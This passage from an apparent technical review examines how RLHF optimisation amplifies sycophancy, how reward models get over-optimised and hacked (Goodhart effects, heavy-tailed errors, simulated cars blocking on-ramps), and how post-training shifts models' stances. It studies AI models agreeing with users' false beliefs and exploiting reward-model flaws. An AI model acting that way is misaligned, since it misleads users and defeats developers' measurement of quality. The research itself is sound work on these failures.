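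B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. They then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the few near-unanimous rejections outweigh the many narrow wins.

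When the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, B can have the wrong sign. The researchers constructed a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They also proved a bound on how misleading B can be. For example, if actual and predicted win rates on mixed pairs are all between 10% and 90%, an average prediction error of 2 percentage points could cancel a bias of up to 0.22. That is nearly as large as the biggest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression on human choices, so the reward model must be fairly accurate for the theory to predict anything from a bias of that size.

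The researchers also conjecture that bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it, and a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the user's misconceptions. They didn't test this, although the experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

To find out how common tilts are, the team took questions from factual benchmarks and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers.

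The reward usually favoured correction, but on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This rate was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar across the reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different opinions, and the researchers didn't control for length or enthusiasm. Some questions also have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

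The best-of-n test is better evidence for the mechanism. The team separated the prompts with a tilt towards agreement from those with a tilt towards correction. They then drew n answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the agreement prompts and less often on the correction prompts. The tilt measured on one model's answers therefore predicted the direction in which the other model's answers changed.

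A version of that second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because tilts on a minority of prompts could raise or lower overall sycophancy, depending on how large the tilts are and how often the starting model already agrees on each prompt.

### The smallest correction that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the least disruptive way to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, they found the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. Training produces it if developers subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

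λ = max( 0, (1/η) × log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

The penalty cancels the factor m₁/m₀, so the odds of agreement return to what they were before training. It subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, so the preferences among agreeing answers and among corrections stay the same. On prompts where optimisation would already reduce sycophancy, λ is zero.

The right penalty λ depends on η. In the example with a few outstanding corrections, λ is 0.79 at η = 0.5, 0.09 at η = 1 and zero at η = 2. A developer who set λ in a mild training run and then optimised harder would penalise agreement unnecessarily. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the reference policy will remain.

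Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers suggest one shared penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Developers would still need to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them during training. A policy trained to raise its score may learn to endorse a false belief in ways the detector misses, for instance by stressing only the evidence for it. Shapira and colleagues note that Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Nobody has yet trained a policy with the minimal correction to see whether it keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

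### Planting a weight and watching it spread

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set one of a reward's preferences themselves, whereas most experiments have to estimate what a reward favours. They took a public reward model from Skywork and gave any answer containing the word "absolutely" an extra 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the model's scores. They then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the modified reward, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first.

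| Training step | Answers with "absolutely", direct | Answers with "absolutely", reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The bonus was the same at every step, so a change in the reward can't explain the jump from 19% to 95% in 30 steps. The experiment also shows that an attribute that starts out very rare can still become dominant. However, the planted weight was large. A gap of 6.81 on the Bradley–Terry scale means raters would choose the answer with the word 99.9% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a policy would pick up a weak preference such as the 60–40 one.

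The slow start probably has to do with how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses its samples. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When only 3% of answers contain "absolutely", about 78% of groups have no answer with the word, so the bonus has no effect on them. As the word becomes more common, more groups contain answers both with and without it, and its use grows faster. This can't explain why the reasoning model was faster, since even fewer of its answers contained the word at the start.

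With the ordinary Skywork reward, Bhaskar and colleagues found that training also changed habits nobody had planted.

| Change during training | Direct | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that end by inviting another question | +18 points | +23 points |
| Answers that praise themselves | +11 points | +22 points |

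Both models were trained against the same reward model, but one added twice as many bullet points and the other nearly twice as much self-praise. Differences like these would be expected from the covariance theorem, because the two models started with different distributions of answers. The same value weights can therefore lead different policies to express different values.

### What the exact solution leaves out

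Actual training may stop well short of the exact solution or take a different route. In Xiao and colleagues' standard RLHF runs at η = 1, the policies ended close to the reference policy. In the planted-word experiment, the KL coefficient of 0.001 corresponds nominally to η = 1,000, and the exact solution would put "absolutely" in almost every answer that could contain it. If training had been equivalent to raising η steadily, the log-odds of the word would have risen linearly. In the direct model, they stayed flat for 40 steps, then rose by about 2 over the next 30 and by more than 4 over the last 30.

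GRPO also changes how score gaps affect training. *RLBFF* (2025) explains that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers get the same reward, because it subtracts the group's average. If most answers in a group are good and a few are excellent, it makes the good ones less likely. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group. If there are only two kinds of answer, each with a fixed score, this division cancels out the size of the gap, so a 51–49 preference pushes the policy as hard as a 99–1 preference. Only the KL penalty then limits how far the policy follows the weaker preference, so policies trained this way may concentrate on narrow majorities even more than the table for the 60–40 split suggests.

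The exact solution treats every prompt separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all of them. A tilt towards agreement on a third of prompts could therefore spread to the rest, or training on the rest, where correction earns more reward, could suppress it. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen. Sampling also limits training, because an answer with very high reward can strongly affect the exact solution even if the policy gives it only once in 10,000 tries, but it has no effect on a training run that never samples it.

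The reward model's scores may also be on the wrong scale. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models often overfit their comparisons. When this happens, a gap of 0.41 no longer corresponds to a 60–40 split, and η = 1 no longer reproduces that split. They suggest using the KL coefficient partly to correct the scale. This would help if the gaps were all too large or too small by the same factor, but not if the reward model ranked answers wrongly, which can lead to over-optimisation.

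## When a rising reward stops meaning better answers

Strong optimisation can concentrate a policy on majority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Over-optimisation, by contrast, comes from the reward model's errors, which let its score keep rising while the answers get worse. To detect this, researchers compare the learned score, called the proxy reward, with the better standard it is meant to approximate, called the gold reward.

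### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting a whole curve with human ratings as the gold reward would take a great many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

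The gold curves follow simple formulas if d stands for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve for each proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.

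The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a gain of βd. This gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

In a hypothetical best-of-n example, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of samples.

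| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Six samples already give nearly two-thirds of the best possible gain. In this case, best-of-n would lose the whole gain only at 200 billion samples, which nobody would draw. Reinforcement learning can go much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and disappears when d is 7.4. The constants don't carry over from one formula to the other. With β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning peak would move to d = 55.

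Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies delayed the fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β moves the peak considerably because the peak's position depends on β exponentially. In the invented case, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

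More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement, while training once on 8,000 did much better.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. They tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

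More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other runs.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can greatly increase its KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

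DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, yet they show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of preference pairs. Their gold standard was GPT-4's comparison of each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With weak KL constraints, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

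Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for either exact formula. They also show that a policy can over-optimise without producing new answers during training, since DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

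### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Up to constants, the largest possible gain in gold reward is

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

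The formula combines two limits, both of which assume that rewards follow a bell curve. The first is that moving K nats from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt, and the best of those is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so picking one of them is no better than picking at random.

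Adding more data therefore raises the maximum gain slowly. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to about 3.0 standard deviations, and 100,000 allow about 3.7.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from NVIDIA and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, optimised against the proxy with best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers by the exponential of their proxy score, which approximates the exact RLHF solution.

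With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit explained more than 94% in all ten settings, including those where random noise had reversed a third of the labels. These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly separate √(log M) from log M. With the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation when labels were noiseless and fit slightly better than √(log M) when they were noisy. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin.

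The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the curve reflects the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might get a different curve.

They advise setting the KL budget in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't give the budget itself, but it does show how much to adjust the budget as M changes. Ten times as many comparisons justify about log 10, or 2.3, more nats. That figure is based on the upper limit on the gain, which depends on M. The gain proved to be achievable depends on √M, so a more cautious adjustment would be 1.15 nats.

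The theory predicts that the gain levels off once the budget exceeds what the data support, but it doesn't predict a fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. An answer therefore gets an average score if the data contain no information about it, and optimising the proxy harder does no harm. Real reward models give some unfamiliar answers very high scores, and such errors must cause the fall.

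### Selecting on noise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law, and Gao and colleagues apply this taxonomy to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error that has nothing to do with quality. Answers with the highest proxy scores will tend to be good answers that were also lucky. If both quantities follow bell curves and average zero, then

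expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, the ratio of gold variance to proxy variance is two-thirds. An answer that scores 3 on the proxy then has an average gold reward of 2. The answer does improve, but the proxy overstates the improvement by half.

The ratio is always positive, so in this model a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average. Selecting on such noise can explain why the gold curve climbs more slowly than the proxy curve, but not why the gold curve later falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap in the initial slopes to this selection effect, and most of the later fall to something else.

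### Errors with heavy tails

Noise in the reward does more damage if it is occasionally very large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

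Such a policy matches the reference policy nearly all the time, but assigns a total probability of 10/t to answers that score above some threshold t. Those answers add at least 10 points to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, with a light one, in which it is exp(−t).

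| Threshold | New share of extreme answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points with almost no KL penalty by changing one answer in 100,000. If the extreme scores come from error, the average quality of its answers stays the same. A KL penalty does not prevent this. But if the error has a light tail and is unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty improves the answers without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit.

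The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely reach a different policy. They think a bad policy is likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its reward further only by making its rare extreme answers more extreme.

They also checked the tails of two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails, and scores for random strings of tokens were mostly consistent with light tails too. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Producing the best string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part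 of the possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

If reward models have light tails, neither heavy tails nor independent noise explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the quality of the answer, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

### Answers the training data didn't cover

A hypothetical example shows how such errors make the gold reward rise and then fall. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary and score 0 on both the proxy and the gold reward. Another 9.9% are good and score 1 on both. The last 0.1% have a flaw absent from the reward model's training data, such as a confidently stated fake citation, and score 2 on the proxy and −1 on the gold reward.

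| Samples (n) | Flawed answers selected | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

No score in the example is higher than 2, so the scores have no heavy tail. The damage comes from a rare type of flawed answer that the reward model ranks above everything else. For the first few dozen samples, selection mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones. After that, few ordinary answers are left to replace, and further selection mainly finds the flawed ones.

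This is extremal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues believe causes most of the fall. Their example is a positive weight on length, which still applies to answers far longer than any the raters saw. The reward model estimates each value's weight only over the range of answers in the comparisons. Optimisation takes the policy outside that range, where the weights that extrapolate worst have the most influence.

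*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence and hypothesizes that it originates in reducing many values to one number. This forces very different answers to share a score, so a reward model may rate a valid proof and a convincing fabrication equally. A policy optimized for that score will then tend to produce whichever is easier.

In causal Goodhart, an attribute correlates with quality without contributing to it, as length often does. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

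### Values that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a reward that omits something people value. In its model, several attributes compete for limited resources, and a proxy reward rises with some of them but does not depend on the others. The paper proves that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Any amount above that minimum uses resources that could raise the proxy further, so the optimiser keeps reducing it.

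As an invented example, suppose an answer has room for 100 units of content, split between useful detail and warnings about risks. Its value to the reader is the square root of the units of detail plus the square root of the units of warnings, but the reward model counts only the detail.

| Stage | Detail | Warnings | Proxy reward | Worth to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with room to spare | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
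| All spare room used | 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| Warnings removed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

While an answer has spare room, more detail can be added without removing anything useful to the reader. Once the space is full, each extra unit of detail replaces a warning. This is another way for answer quality to rise and then fall as the reward increases, because the reward model here scores detail correctly but gives no weight to warnings.

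Learned reward models rarely ignore an attribute completely, and a KL penalty keeps most attributes from reaching their minimum. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which the proxy can still be catastrophic. In one example, the proxy gives its highest score to the outcome people value least. Under the same kind of exponential weighting that RLHF uses, probability shifts among the outcomes while optimisation is weak, then concentrates entirely on the worst one as it strengthens.

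### What would make a proxy safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if no change in policy can raise its average while lowering the average true reward. If a policy may give any mix of answers, the only unhackable proxies are a constant reward, which provides no guidance, and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

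A proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls, even when the proxy ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1, because averages depend on the gaps between rewards, which the proxy gets wrong. Fully optimising the proxy would do no harm in this case, because the same answer is best on both measures. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible change of policy, but gives little indication of how often real training does damage.

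*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition that more proxies can meet, requiring only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated for the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with short journeys. The trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while other drivers wait indefinitely.

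This bar is stricter than over-optimisation. In the example of the flawed answers, best-of-100 is past the peak but still far better than the reference policy, while best-of-1,000 is reward hacking. The two rewards in that example have a correlation of 0.95 on the reference policy's answers, so a high correlation alone is no protection. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the outcome:

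gold gain / σ_gold ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

Here r is the correlation, each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy, and χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. χ² grows in proportion to the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-10 in the example, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.40, and the actual gain is 0.53. For best-of-1,000, the loss can be at most 0.37, and the actual loss is 0.36. Developers can't apply the formula directly, because estimating r requires the gold reward.

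Their own RLHF experiment again used a larger reward model as the true reward. Training without any penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. A reward model can therefore correlate with the true reward and still leave a policy scoring well below where it started.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a much more capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, however it brings them about. They calculate how much information about people's preferences such a reward must contain to be safe:

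bits required ≥ ( 1 / attainability ) × rarity of safe outcomes

Attainability is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about. The rarity term is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become a smaller share of all outcomes. The designer has to convey a long list of safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible. If the rarity term were 2.3 bits and attainability were one in a million, both made-up figures, the reward would need at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

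The basic theorem assumes that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It may therefore not apply to real reward models, which are useful because they generalise from one answer to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward and argue that the required number remains huge, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If the agent could nearly always reach some outcome in each large group, the requirement would be modest.

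The bleak result also depends on how good an arbitrary outcome is. In Aouad and colleagues' model, answers that the data give no information about are as good on average as the reference policy's, so excess optimisation only wastes effort. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes are far worse than the status quo, so an agent that reaches an essentially arbitrary one does great harm. Bad text from a chat model is closer to the first case, and an agent that controls a power grid could be closer to the second.

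Limited optimisation is useful even in their model. They prove that, under a mild condition, any amount of information is enough for some reward and some strength of optimisation to do better than the status quo. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The result uses the same kind of KL-penalised objective as RLHF and, like Gao and colleagues' curves, implies that the best strength is somewhere in the middle, but the proof doesn't show where.

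### A gold model is not a person

The formulas rest on experiments in which one model, the gold model, stood in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues note that their curves capture only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not between the gold model and what people want. The two models also belonged to the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors. If both overrate long answers, padding an answer raises both scores and looks like a real improvement.

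One of the paper's examples shows how fallible a gold model can be. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes, which got −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. That answer got 0.55, so the gold score counted it as an improvement on "A sponge".

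Laidlaw and colleagues usually trained a policy directly on the true reward as an upper limit. They left this out for RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge. It came from a different model family from their policies, which reduces the risk of shared errors, but such judges have their own biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

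Errors shared by the reward model and the model used as judge would make the measured fall in answer quality too small or too late, so the synthetic curves probably understate over-optimisation by human standards. The fall isn't an artefact of using models as judges. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues on RLHF for summaries, in which heavy optimisation eventually produced nonsense. However, the synthetic experiments can't establish the KL divergence at which people would start to prefer the earlier answers.

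### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the preferred answer in comparisons it hasn't seen. If all its errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the result of optimisation. At 75% accuracy, half of the rise in proxy reward would reflect real improvement, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% would.

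In the example of the flawed answers, when two of the reference policy's answers differ in quality, the reward model picks the better one 98.9% of the time. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling against it gives worse results than no optimisation at all. Flawed answers are too rare under the reference policy to affect accuracy much, but strong selection finds them.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model with the same settings.

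Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tend to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. The results also depended on the gold model. Under best-of-n, the gold score hardly fell when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the labels were reversed.

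The figures may be optimistic, because the ten models shared a base model and differed only in label noise. Reward models used in practice also differ in their data and base models, and Malik and colleagues' PPO results suggest that the choice of base model can matter a lot. For DPO and related methods, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the policy's win rate among models of the same size.

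Wen and colleagues also found that having the reward model rank five answers to each prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top answer with a middling one for PPO, which moves the policy further. Errors among the best answers matter more as optimisation gets stronger, and a random sample of the reference policy's answers contains few top answers.

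## How models' expressed values move during post-training

Actual training may stop far short of the exact solution, and SFT may have changed the model's answers before training uses any reward. To find out which stage moves a model's values most, researchers save copies of the model during training and ask each copy the same questions. Only some of these studies use a learned reward model, so the others are weaker evidence about RLHF.

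### Stances on contested topics

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances in models' answers on eleven topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They took 50 questions on each topic from PRISM and drew five answers to each question from every saved checkpoint of each model. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

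A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities, so it is three numbers that add up to 1. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the number comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If support rises from 20% to 50% and gets there a tenth of the way through the stage, the drift magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.1.

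The team began with SFT, which involves no reward. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets. WildChat contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at about that point, so the change may have been even faster. Alpaca hardly affected the neutral share but raised support by 15 points.

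Developers use both WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, but the two datasets differ in their typical stance. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Some of the apparent even-handedness of a model trained on WildChat therefore probably comes from GPT-3.5's refusals.

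The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two preference datasets: hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, the latter a public collection of AI-rated answers. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Only PPO used a learned reward model, which they trained on the same preference pairs.

Most stances changed little after SFT. In the UltraFeedback results for abortion, immigration and climate change, most shares moved by 13 points or less. The main exception was climate change, where PPO raised support for action by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27.

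Bhatia and colleagues attribute this stability to a low "value gap" in the data, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs in both datasets had almost the same stance. A reward model trained on such pairs learns mainly about tone, length and style. Stances can still shift if they tend to appear alongside something that raises the reward, such as detail.

### Training on pairs that disagree

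To test this explanation, the team built a dataset with a large value gap. They had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it. They labelled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data, and the opposing answer throughout the other. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

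| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

Preference training can therefore override SFT. The paper argues that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely expresses after SFT, and cites the 46-point rise as an example (the main text mislabels it as a rise in support for immigration). The abortion results don't fit this account, because at most a tenth of the model's answers opposed abortion before DPO and at least nine-tenths did afterwards.

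The paper's claim that a small β in DPO keeps the policy close to the reference policy is also doubtful. In the paper's formula, β is the penalty coefficient, so a small β means a large η and should let the policy move further. The researchers report that their tests with different values of β support their account. Such results are possible in an unfinished run because β also multiplies the gradient from each pair, so a larger β could speed up early learning even though it would hold the final policy closer to the reference.

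DPO didn't shift Llama's values in the intended direction on every topic. When the preferred answers were meant to support racism, Llama's support for it fell by 7 points. Its earlier training may have been too strong to overturn, or Qwen may not have written convincingly racist answers.

### Why PPO barely moved

The PPO results seem to contradict the theory that optimisation amplifies preferences. Bhatia and colleagues attribute these results to the KL penalty, and they did find larger drifts when they weakened it. But the penalty coefficient was 0.05 for PPO (η = 20) and 0.1 for DPO (η = 10), so in principle PPO was freer to drift than DPO.

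At η = 20, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The reward model was trained on pairs in which the same stance always won, so it should have learned a gap of at least one point. The exact solution would then give the preferred stance nearly every time. Either PPO stopped far short of that solution, or the reward model's preference didn't carry over to the policy's own answers.

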